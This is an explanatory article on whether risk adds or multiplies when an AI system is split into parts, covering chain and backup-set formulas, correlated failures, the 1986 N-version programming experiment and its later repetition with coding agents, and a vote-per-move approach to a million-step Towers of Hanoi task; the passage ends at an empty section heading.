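# Does risk add up or multiply when an AI model is split into smaller specialized parts?

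## How the failure chances of parts combine

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can be one large model or many smaller parts. A part may be a language model (a program trained on text that writes, answers questions and carries out tasks), a specialized neural network or ordinary software. Designers can connect parts in sequence, so that each one works on the output of the one before, or run several copies on the same question and count votes. They can also add a router, which decides which part handles an input, or give separate jobs to a team of agents, which are models that take many actions in a row with little supervision. Splitting a system can make it cheaper to run, easier to test or better at narrow tasks, but it also changes how the system can fail.

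Engineers faced the same problem long before AI. According to *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994), reliability became a technical idea just after the First World War, when people compared the safety of airplanes with one, two and four engines by counting accidents per hour of flight. Each extra engine is another part that can fail, but it can also serve as a backup. A four-engine airplane is more dangerous than one with a single engine of the same make if it needs all four to stay in the air, but far safer if it can fly on any one of them.

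Whether risk adds up or multiplies depends on how the parts are arranged. In a chain, which fails if any one part fails, the chances of success multiply. Success becomes less likely with every added part, and the chances of failure nearly add as long as they are small. In a backup set, which fails only if all its parts fail, the chances of failure multiply and the risk drops steeply. The product of two probabilities is usually smaller than either, because probabilities lie between zero and one, whereas in everyday speech risks that multiply grow fast. The rules for chains and backup sets both assume independence, meaning that the failure of one part doesn't change the probability that another fails. If a router picks a single part for each input, the overall failure rate is an average of the parts' failure rates.

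### Chains

Suppose that a part fails on a given input with probability p, and so succeeds with probability 1 − p. For a chain of two parts to succeed, both have to succeed. If their failures are independent, that happens with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Subtracting this from one gives the chain's probability of failure, p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. This is the sum of the two failure probabilities, less a small correction for the inputs on which both parts fail, which the sum counts twice. For n parts that all fail with probability p,

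chain failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and the result stays close to n × p while n × p is small. Five parts that each fail 1% of the time give a chain that fails 4.9% of the time, where plain addition gives 5%. With a hundred parts the two answers separate: addition gives 100%, the formula 63%. The break-even point, at which the chain is as likely to fail as to work, comes at 69 parts.

Engineers call this rule Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, who worked on Germany's V-1 missile during the Second World War. According to Høyland and Rausand, the first ten missiles all exploded on the launching pad or came down too soon, although the builders had paid careful attention to the quality of the parts. Lusser explained that a machine can be unreliable even when each part is reliable, if enough parts are connected in a chain.

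The law can also be used in reverse, to work out how often each part may fail. In *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, Carhart (1952) started from a missile that may fail 5% of the time. Each component may fail 1% of the time if the missile consists of five main components, but only 0.1% of the time if the engineer counts fifty smaller ones. With fifty components that each work 99% of the time, the missile would work only 60% of the time, and with three hundred, only 5%.

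Developers of AI agents now use the same arithmetic. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) states that a sequence of agents gets its reliability figure "the way a series system is certified", by bounding each agent's reliability and reporting the product of the bounds. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, also gives the product formula, but warns that it assumes agents fail independently, which is often false because they share models, data and infrastructure.

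A chain in this strict sense cannot recover from a part's mistake. If a later part detects and corrects an earlier mistake, the system fails less often than the formula predicts.

### Backup sets and votes

A backup set fails only if every part fails, so if the failures are independent, its failure probability is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Three parts that each fail 1% of the time all fail together one time in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). Backups help even when the parts are unreliable. In Carhart's example, a missile guidance system that fails a quarter of the time has a second one beside it, ready to take over. Both fail together a sixteenth of the time, so the backup raises reliability from 75% to 94% without improving the equipment.

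Carhart added the condition that the device that switches from one guidance system to the other must itself be reliable. This condition matters even more for AI, because a wrong answer from a language model often looks just like a right one. Having one right answer among three does not ensure that the system will use it. The system needs a combining rule, a procedure that turns the parts' outputs into one output. Where an easy and certain test exists (a password either opens the file or does not), one right answer is enough and the backup formula applies. Elsewhere, designers commonly use a majority vote.

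The simplest such vote has three parts and goes wrong when at least two of them are wrong. There are three ways to choose the pair that fails while the remaining part works, each with probability p²(1 − p), and one way for all three to fail, with probability p³. Together:

failure of a two-out-of-three vote = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

At p = 1% this comes to 0.03%, or about one failure in 3,400 inputs. That failure rate is about 34 times lower than a single part's and about 300 times higher than that of three true backups. The vote improves on its members only if they are right more often than wrong. At p = 50% it changes nothing, and at p = 60% it fails 65% of the time. In *Odds Law*, a mathematical study of how to combine unreliable problem-solvers, Aksu (2026) proves the general result for any odd number of independent voters. As voters are added, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks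 exponentially if each is right more than half the time, and grows toward certainty if each is right less than half the time.

When parts are unequally reliable, a majority vote among them can fail more often than the best part alone. If three independent parts fail 1%, 10% and 40% of the time, their vote fails 4.4% of the time, mostly because the two weaker parts outvote the strong one. That is an improvement on the parts' average failure rate of 17%, but using only the best part would lower the rate to 1%. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a voting system with its best single agent. It also gives the combining rule a failure probability of its own. If the rule fails with probability v and the vote among the parts fails with probability F, the system fails with probability v + (1 − v)F, which cannot fall below v however many voters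 the designer adds.

### What holds without independence

Independence is a strong assumption and often false. In a 1986 experiment, twenty-seven separately written programs failed together far more often than independence predicts. Some bounds hold even without independence. A chain fails whenever any part fails, so its failure probability is at least that of its worst part and at most the sum of the parts' failure probabilities. It equals that sum only if no two parts ever fail on the same input. A backup set fails only when all its parts fail on the same input, so its failure probability is at most that of its best part, and is zero if no input makes every part fail.

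These limits go back to George Boole's work on logic in the 1850s, and mathematicians name them after Maurice Fréchet, who derived them explicitly in 1935. In symbols, for parts with failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

largest pᵢ ≤ chain failure ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ (or 1, if the sum exceeds 1)

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1) (or 0, if that is negative) ≤ backup-set failure ≤ smallest pᵢ

A chain of five parts that each fail 1% of the time will fail between 1% and 5% of the time, depending on how much their failures overlap. If the failures are independent, the rate is 4.9%, close to the maximum. A set of three backups that each fail 1% of the time will fail between 0% and 1% of the time, and independence gives 0.0001%, close to the minimum. If parts tend to fail on the same inputs, the product formula therefore slightly overstates the risk of a chain and greatly understates the risk of a backup set.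 Bhardwaj and colleagues likewise find that designers overestimate how much redundancy helps AI agents when failures occur together.

A majority vote can fail more often than any of the parts that vote. Suppose three parts, A, B and C, each fail on 1% of inputs, but always in pairs. A and B fail together on 0.5% of inputs, A and C on another 0.5%, and B and C on another 0.5%. The vote fails whenever any pair fails, which is on 1.5% of inputs.

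Limits that hold without any assumptions are wide. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that for a chain of m parts, the guaranteed reliability drops to zero once the parts' average reliability falls to 1 − 1/m. This happens with four parts at 75% or a hundred parts at 99%. For the hundred-part chain, the general limits allow any failure rate from 1% to 100%. To narrow that range, an engineer has to know something about how the parts fail together.

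### Common causes and the beta factor

A common cause is one fault or condition that makes several parts fail at once, such as a power cut or a flaw in a design that the parts share. Rausand and Lundteigen's engineering lectures, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish the root cause from the coupling factor, which is what the parts have in common that exposes all of them to the root cause. The coupling factors they list include the same design, software, procedures and location. Three copies of one language model, each with a different set of instructions, share at least the same design and software.

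The usual way to put numbers on this is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It needs only one figure beyond the failure probability p of a part. The figure, β (beta), is the fraction of a part's failures that come from common causes. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) set the model out as follows. Each part fails on its own with probability (1 − β)p. With probability βp a common cause strikes, and then every part fails. A backup set of n parts therefore fails with probability of about

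((1 − β)p)ⁿ + βp

If three backups each fail 1% of the time and a tenth of those failures come from common causes (β = 0.1), the independent term is 0.009³, or less than one in a million. The common-cause term is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. The set therefore fails on about one input in a thousand, which is a thousand times more often than if all failures were independent, even though nine tenths of each backup's failures are. Adding more backups barely helps. Two backups fail together 0.108% of the time, three fail together 0.100% of the time, and a fourth leaves the rate at 0.100%. Cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the three-backup set almost ten times less likely to fail.

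Rausand and Lundteigen point out that the common-cause term is the same for a pair of backups as for a two-out-of-three vote, because the model assumes that a common cause makes every part fail. The table shows the result of each assumption for parts that each fail on 1% of inputs.

| Arrangement | Independent failures | Possible range under any dependence | A tenth of failures from common causes |
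|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 5 | 4.9% | 1% to 5% | 4.5% |
| Chain of 100 | 63% | 1% to 100% | 60% |
| Backup set of 3 | 0.0001% | 0% to 1% | 0.10% |
| Two-out-of-three vote | 0.03% | 0% to 1.5% | 0.12% |

For industrial equipment, β comes mostly from checklists. The international safety standard IEC 61508 has one with 37 questions on topics such as physical separation, diversity of design and staff training. It yields values between 0.5% and 5% for the controllers that make decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for devices such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report the complaint that its scores "seem a bit arbitrary". An older checklist they describe, from 1987, gives values from 0.1% to 30%. None of these figures measures how often two language models err together, so somebody has to measure that separately.

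The model is also crude because it assumes that every common cause makes all the parts fail. Records from nuclear plants show that common causes often leave some parts working. Even so, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission document, the model is reasonably accurate in some cases for up to three or four backups, and generally overestimates the risk of failure beyond that. The original version also applies to identical parts, which makes it harder to use for AI systems that mix strong and weak models. Tunctürk and colleagues adapt it by treating shared failures as a fraction of the strongest agent's failures, since all the agents cannot fail together more often than the strongest one fails.

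AI models can fail together without a shared event, because some inputs are harder for all of them. Aksu models this with a hidden factor that represents everything the voters have in common on a given input. Once that factor is fixed, the voters err independently. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of inputs on which a typical voter is wrong more often than right. If hard inputs lower each voter's accuracy from 95% to 60%, a large enough vote still gets them right. If accuracy drops to 40% on one input in fifty, the majority gets nearly all of those inputs wrong, and the failure rate stays near 2% whether there are a hundred voters or a million. Aksu also calculates how many independent voters would have a vote share that fluctuates as much as a correlated committee's. For a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 between any two, the answer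 is about ten.

### Expected loss and the chance of a disaster

So far "risk" has meant the probability that the system fails. Insurers and economists often use it to mean the expected loss, which is the size of each possible loss times its probability, added over all the possibilities. If the total loss is the sum of the losses that the parts cause, risk in this sense does add up, because the expected total loss equals the sum of the parts' expected losses. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that this holds even when the parts' losses are not independent.

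If ten AI services each have a 1% chance per year of causing a $1 million loss, the expected annual loss is $10,000 for each service and $100,000 for all ten, however their failures are related. The distribution of losses does depend on how the failures are related. If they are independent, some loss occurs in 9.6% of years, and the chance that all ten services fail in the same year is one in a hundred billion billion. If a single common cause is behind every failure, 99% of years pass without any loss, and the remaining 1% each bring a loss of the full $10 million. This difference matters a great deal to a company that can survive a loss of $3 million but not one of $10 million, and the company cannot determine which case it is in from the failure rates of the separate services alone.

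Sienicki and Sienicki add two cautions. First, interaction between parts can change the losses. A communications breakdown, for example, does more damage while the power grid is also down, so adding expected losses that an analyst estimated for each part in isolation may give the wrong total. Second, an expected loss can't stand in for the probability of a particular catastrophe, which the analyst has to define and estimate separately.

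### The unsplit model as the baseline

A single model that does a five-step task has five chances to make a mistake, just as a chain of five specialized parts does, so Lusser's law alone is not an argument against splitting. If each step independently goes wrong on 1% of inputs, both designs fail 4.9% of the time. Splitting changes the risk only if it changes the error rates, the connections between the steps, or the checks on them.

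The overall failure rate also depends on whether the steps fail on the same inputs. If each of five steps has a 1% failure rate, a single model may fail at all five on the same difficult inputs, so its overall failure rate is closer to 1% than to 5%. Five specialists with the same error rates but different blind spots spread their failures over more inputs, so the system fails more often. Different blind spots are valuable when parts serve as backups for each other, but they are a drawback in a chain unless the specialists are also better at their steps.

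Splitting a model creates handoffs between the parts, and information can get lost in them. If each of the four handoffs between five parts goes wrong on 0.5% of inputs, and the error rate at each step stays at 1%, the system fails 6.8% of the time instead of 4.9%. To match the single model, the specialists have to cut their error rate to about 0.6% per step. These formulas cover only faults in a particular step or handoff. They leave out failures that occur even though every part did what its specification required.

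Splitting a model helps most by letting a designer check each part's output before passing it on. Aksu gives a rule for how much a check helps, with reliability expressed as odds, so that 99% becomes 99 to 1. A check multiplies the odds by the rate at which it accepts correct outputs divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If a check accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, it multiplies the odds by nine, so an accepted output from a 99% reliable step is correct with odds of 891 to 1. A chain of five such steps, each checked this way and retried whenever the check rejects its output, fails about 0.56% of the time.

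A fair comparison also gives the unsplit model a check. One equally good check on its finished work lowers its failure rate from 4.9% to 0.57%, practically the same as the split system's rate, so splitting helps very little at five steps. At a hundred steps, checking every step leaves a failure rate of 10.6%, while a single check at the end leaves 16.1% and requires the model to do the whole job about two and a half times on average before a result passes. The difference would be larger still if a short step is easier to check than a long finished product, as it may be. However, if an unsplit model writes out its intermediate results, each step can be checked without splitting the model.

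The figures for both arrangements depend on each new attempt having an independent chance of being right. If a model makes the same mistake on the same input every time, each retry adds another chance that the check will miss it.

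## The 1986 test of twenty-seven programs written from one specification

Running several copies of one program protects against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the program, since every copy makes the same mistake on the same input. In the 1970s Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed a remedy called N-version programming, in which several teams write the program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority's answer. If separately written versions also fail independently, the formulas for majority votes apply, and a few ordinary programs can form a very reliable system.

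Engineers were relying on separately written programs before anyone had properly tested whether such programs fail independently. The Airbus A310 had two different programs controlling its wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs kept differing. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the results differed. Knight and Leveson described the first large experiment on this question in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

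### The experiment

The task came from an aerospace company. A program receives simulated radar reflections and decides whether they show a threat that warrants launching an interceptor missile. It checks fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the answers using rules that change with each input. Each run produces 241 yes-or-no results, the last of which is whether to launch.

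Twenty-seven students wrote the program in Pascal, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. They received fifteen sample inputs with the right answers and instructions not to discuss the work with each other. Each finished version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson drew a new set of 200 for each version, because using the same set for every version would have removed the same faults from all of them.

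The versions then ran on a million random inputs. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program, which had already gone through several million tests. Knight and Leveson estimated that a million of these inputs correspond to about twenty years of real use.

Twenty-three of the twenty-seven programs were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. The worst program failed 9,656 times, about half of all the failures in the experiment.

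To test for independence, Knight and Leveson calculated from these failure rates how often two or more versions should fail on the same input. If version i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that none of them fails is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and the chance that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum over all versions of the probability that this version fails and the other twenty-six work. What remains, 1 − P₀ − P₁, is the chance that two or more fail. With the observed failure rates it comes to about 127 inputs in a million, a figure that Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* also gives. The actual number was 1,255.

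| Versions failing on the same input | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 981,165 | 983,539 |
| One | 18,708 | 15,206 |
| Two | 126 | 551 |
| Three or more | less than 1 | 704 |

On two of the inputs, eight versions failed together. If the versions failed independently, the number of joint failures would typically differ from the expected 127 by about 11. The actual excess was around a hundred times that. Knight and Leveson calculated this ratio, called z, as 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

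The table also agrees with what the general formulas imply for chains. Because the failures overlapped, fewer inputs than expected made any program fail. A chain of all twenty-seven programs would have failed on 1.65% of inputs, slightly less than the 1.88% expected if the programs failed independently.

Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs, so a shared teacher or classroom doesn't explain the overlap. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of those inputs too. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together in the whole experiment.

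Some of the overlap came from programmers making the same mistake. One condition requires the program to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points. The points are on a line if the angle is zero, which means the other two are in the same direction, or if it is 180 degrees, which means the measured point is between them. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed on all 37 inputs where the second did.

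However, programs that share a mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Each of their versions failed between 71 and 206 times because of this, but two or more of them failed on the same input only eight times. Knight and Leveson later found that seemingly unrelated faults in different places could also make versions fail on the same inputs. The number of shared faults is therefore a poor measure of how often versions fail together.

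### Why separate work is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how programs can fail together even if their programmers never influenced each other. As in Aksu's model of voters, this happens because some inputs are harder than others. Of all the programs that people might write for a given specification, θ(x) (theta) is the fraction that fail on input x. Later authors call θ the difficulty function.

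Now pick two of these programs at random, independently of each other. On input x each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². The next step is to average over the inputs that the system will meet in use. A single program fails with probability E[θ], the average difficulty, and two programs fail together with probability E[θ²], the average of the squared difficulty. The average of a square always equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

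probability that both fail = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The second measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Multiplying the two programs' failure rates therefore assumes that difficulty doesn't vary.

Suppose that no program fails on 99% of inputs, and that 10% of programs fail on each of the remaining 1%, the hard inputs. A single program then fails on one input in a thousand. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. They actually fail together on one in ten thousand (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1), which is a hundred times as often. If the first program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the chance that the second also fails rises from 0.1% to 10%.

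The tables from the 1986 experiment imply that an average pair of versions failed together on about 13 of the million inputs. Multiplying the two versions' failure rates gives an expected 0.36 inputs, so the actual number was about 36 times as high.

Variation in difficulty makes predictions that assume independent failures even less accurate for larger votes. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of difficulty, so they constructed a plausible case in which about 1% of inputs are hard and each of these makes at most a tenth of programs fail. In this case, a vote of five versions fails about a hundred times less often than one version, but it would fail more than a hundred thousand times less often if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen versions in their model, compared with five under independence. Adding versions can even increase the failure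 rate if some inputs make more than half of all programs fail. In one of their examples, the failure rate is lowest with seven versions and rises with more.

### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from one population, with a single difficulty function. A manager could instead make the teams work differently, for example by giving them different programming languages or testing methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to this case. Method A has its own difficulty function, θA, and method B has θB. For one program from each,

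probability that both fail = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term is the covariance. It is positive if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other, and negative if they tend to be easy under the other. So in principle two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that each method has its own 1% of hard inputs, and that 10% of the programs written that way fail on each of them. If both methods find the same inputs hard, two programs, one from each method, fail together on 100 inputs in a million, as before. If the methods share half of their hard inputs, the number falls to 50. If they share none, the two programs never fail together, compared with the one in a million that independence predicts.

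Real methods seem to fall well short of this. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the correlation of difficulty was positive in the 1986 data and negative in another experiment, which it describes as rather contrived. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) analyzed 89,402 programs written to 60 specifications and found that using different programming languages made programs less likely to fail together, but apparently not by much.

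If method B produces much less reliable programs than method A, a pair with one program from each can fail together more often than two programs from method A. For two-out-of-three votes, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing methods. Littlewood and colleagues add that with some combinations of difficulty functions, a vote among three programs written by different methods fails more often than one among three programs written by the same method.

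Boeing decided against multiple software versions for its 777 airliner because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers. That communication helps to catch errors in the requirements that would otherwise end up in every version.

### The dispute over the experiment

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the 1986 result for years. The main critics were Avizienis, who taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quoted their objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

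Avizienis wrote that the experiment measured only a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, much lower than any rate the UCLA group had published, and that the UCLA experiments had used students too. One participant at Irvine had more than ten years of professional experience, and that participant's version failed on the same inputs as one by a Virginia student with no professional experience. This evidence rebuts the charge of poor quality, but one experienced participant is too few to show how teams of professionals would have done.

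The critics also said the task was too small to give programmers much room to differ. Its specification ran to six pages, and the shortest program had about 330 lines. A later UCLA experiment had a 64-page specification and programs of at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson answered that the programs in both experiments were small by industrial standards, since even a medium-sized program has 50,000 lines or more. They argued that the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left programmers less freedom than they had in the 1986 test.

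Joseph objected to the definition of failure, arguing that if two of three versions are wrong in different ways, no wrong answer wins the vote and the system can at least detect the problem. Knight and Leveson held that a system has still failed if it gives no answer when one is needed. They also reported that voting on each of the 241 results separately gave the same figures. Joseph's objection matters more where stopping is safe, as with railway signals that can turn red, than for a program that has to keep an aircraft in the air.

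Another criticism was that better development and testing would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson cited a study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, which found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused correlated failures. They suggested that people who write tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs. UCLA was also said to have obtained different results, but Knight and Leveson found no sign that anyone there had tested for independence. The UCLA papers counted identical faults instead of how often programs failed together.

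Knight and Leveson had themselves acknowledged the limitation that their experiment covered only one task. By the time of their reply, a group led by Eckhardt at NASA had tested twenty programs from four universities and also rejected independence. Together with the theory, these results make independence hard to defend as a default assumption, since it would require every input to be equally difficult. Neither experiment can establish how much co-failure to expect on a new task.

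The uncertainty matters most for systems such as flight controls, where regulators accept about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that an engineer needs about 46,000 tests in a row without a failure to be 99% confident that the failure rate is below one in ten thousand, a far less demanding target.

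### Several versions or one good one

N-version programming can be worthwhile even if the versions are not independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, give figures for all possible two-out-of-three votes among the 1986 programs. On average, a single version failed on 698 of the million inputs and a vote failed on 37, about 19 times fewer. If the failures had been independent, the average vote would have failed on only about one input.

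These figures are averages, and some votes did worse than some single versions. Six versions never failed, so no vote could have beaten them. But a buyer who had seen only the 200 acceptance tests could not have known which six to choose, so voting is useful partly because it reduces the risk of relying on a bad program.

Three versions also cost more than one, and the developer could instead spend the extra money improving a single program. Hatton (1997) concluded in *N-version design versus one good version* that several versions are more reliable than one good one and cost-effective in the long run, especially where failure is expensive. According to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Lui Sha reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2001, that with a fixed budget it is almost always better to put all the time and money into one version, even if the versions fail independently.

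The disagreement is largely about how much reliability the extra money buys. Testing a single program brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In a large set of IBM problem reports, a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Writing a second or third version may then be a cheaper way to improve reliability, but only if the versions don't share the remaining faults.

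Hatton's argument assumed that voting helps more as the versions get better. Littlewood and colleagues checked this against data and found no consistent pattern. When they removed the worst ten of the 1986 versions, the advantage of voting over a single version rose from a factor of 19 to a factor of 59. In the NASA experiment, which tested its programs under six sets of conditions, voting helped less where single versions failed less often. It cut failures by factors of 12 and 64 under the two sets of conditions in which single versions failed most, but by factors of only two to five under the other four, where single versions failed on less than 0.05% of inputs.

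### Programs written by language models

Language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They gave the original specification to 23 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen, running in five coding tools. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

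Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. The other 21 failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, while the formula for independent failures predicts 115. Among the Pascal programs alone, there were 419 such inputs, and the formula predicts fewer than three. Switching to another language or another company's model often made no difference. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs.

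The two conditions that programs most often got wrong, which caused most of the errors, both test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie nearly in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The specification was the same as in 1986, and a few hard conditions again caused most of the co-failures, whichever model wrote the program.

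Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for three programs voting together. This threefold improvement is much smaller than the nineteenfold one in 1986, and much of it is due to one bad program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is useful in practice, but their figures support this mainly as protection against the occasional very bad program.

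Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, addressed the objection that a single task is weak evidence. They had twelve models, mostly small or older ones, write programs for 224 programming-contest problems. Programs that passed three basic tests went on to a full set of about thirty. On average, a program passed the full set 88% of the time. A vote of three programs passed 90% of the time and a vote of five 91%, less than half the improvement that independent failures would have brought.

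Using different models helped much more than changing the instructions. Voting achieved 27% of the possible gain when all three voters came from the same model, and 44% when they came from at least two. Changing the wording of the request, for example by asking for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference. A designer who splits a job among several copies of one model with different instructions should therefore expect the copies to share most of their weaknesses, at least when writing code.

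The strongest models shared fewer failures with the others, so groups of newer models may do better. But strong models also make fewer errors for a vote to correct. The most reliable pair in the study, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 97% when their programs voted together, while GPT-OSS alone reached 98%.

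## A million-step puzzle divided into single moves

Those program experiments all held their votes on finished programs. A designer can instead divide a long task into small steps and hold a vote after each one, so that the other voters can overrule an error before later steps build on it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a puzzle of 1,048,575 moves. Its system, MAKER, used a language model to choose every move and solved the puzzle without a mistake.

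The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and twenty disks take just over a million.

A few lines of ordinary code can solve the puzzle, but Meyerson and colleagues chose it because every step has a known right answer and one wrong move ruins the solution. When other researchers asked leading models in 2025 to write out the whole solution in one answer, the models did well with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) but failed almost every time with more.

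### One call for each move

MAKER makes a new call to the model for every move. Each call contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy that requires no planning. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, and both go into the next call. No call contains the history of the game, so each one stays short however long the game lasts.

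MAKER generates answers for the same move until one answer has k more votes than any other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly. If all the answers agree, the move takes only k votes. MAKER discards any answer that breaks the required format or exceeds 750 tokens (words or pieces of words) and generates another.

The model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Meyerson and colleagues first measured the error rates of several models on a sample of moves, then calculated how much each would cost to run for a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle without an error. GPT-4.1-mini was the cheapest of the proprietary models, although o3-mini, a reasoning model, made fewer errors per move.

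### Why a lead of three votes is enough

Suppose that each answer is right with probability p, and that all wrong answers to a given move are identical. This is the worst case for the vote, because different wrong answers would split their support. Now take any sequence of votes in which the right answer reaches a lead of k. If the sequence contains j wrong votes, it contains j + k right ones, and its probability is pʲ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʲ. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and the reverse, gives a mirror-image sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability pʲ(1 − p)ʲ⁺ᵏ. Whatever the value of j, the right answer's sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The same ratio must hold for all the sequences together, so

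chance that the vote picks the right move = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

and the chance of a flawless solution is this number raised to the power of the number of moves, as for any chain.

At an error rate of one in a thousand, the odds that a single answer is right are 999 to 1. Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote multiplies its odds of being right by 999.

| Required lead | Chance that a move is wrong | Expected wrong moves in the whole puzzle | Chance of a flawless solution |
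|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | 1,049 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in 998,000 | 1.05 | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in 997 million | 0.001 | 99.9% |

With one vote per move, the chance of success has 455 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. An ordinary two-out-of-three vote would succeed about 4% of the time. It does worse than requiring a lead of two votes because one more answer decides a one-to-one tie, while under the lead rule voting continues until one answer is two votes ahead.

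The required lead grows very slowly as the task gets longer. At the same error rate, a 95% chance of success requires a lead of three for a million moves and four for a billion. Even a model that gets one move in ten wrong could solve the million-move puzzle with a lead of eight, if its errors are independent.

### What larger pieces would cost

The total number of valid answers needed is the number of moves times the votes per move. With a lead of three votes and few errors, the puzzle takes a little over three million. For longer tasks, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, s, so the total grows as s log s, and doubling the length of the task slightly more than doubles the total.

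The calculation changes if each call has to produce several moves. An answer with m moves is entirely right with probability pᵐ, and errors in different places produce different wrong answers. Most of these match no other answer, so they add to the cost without helping to settle the vote. The cost for the whole task is proportional to

s × k / (pᵐ⁻¹(2p − 1))

which grows exponentially with m. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a thousand moves per call would cost 2.7 times as much as single moves, and ten thousand would cost 22,000 times as much. At an error rate of one in ten, just a hundred moves per call would raise the cost about 34,000 times.

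The formula gives a much weaker reason to cut small pieces down to single moves. With one error per thousand moves, giving each call ten moves adds less than 1% to the cost. It might even save money, because the model would be sent the same instructions less often, an expense the formula leaves out. The better argument for single moves is that a model makes more errors as its context (the text it has to take into account) gets longer. The formula omits this too, since it assumes the same error rate per move however many moves each call handles.

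### Did the errors occur independently?

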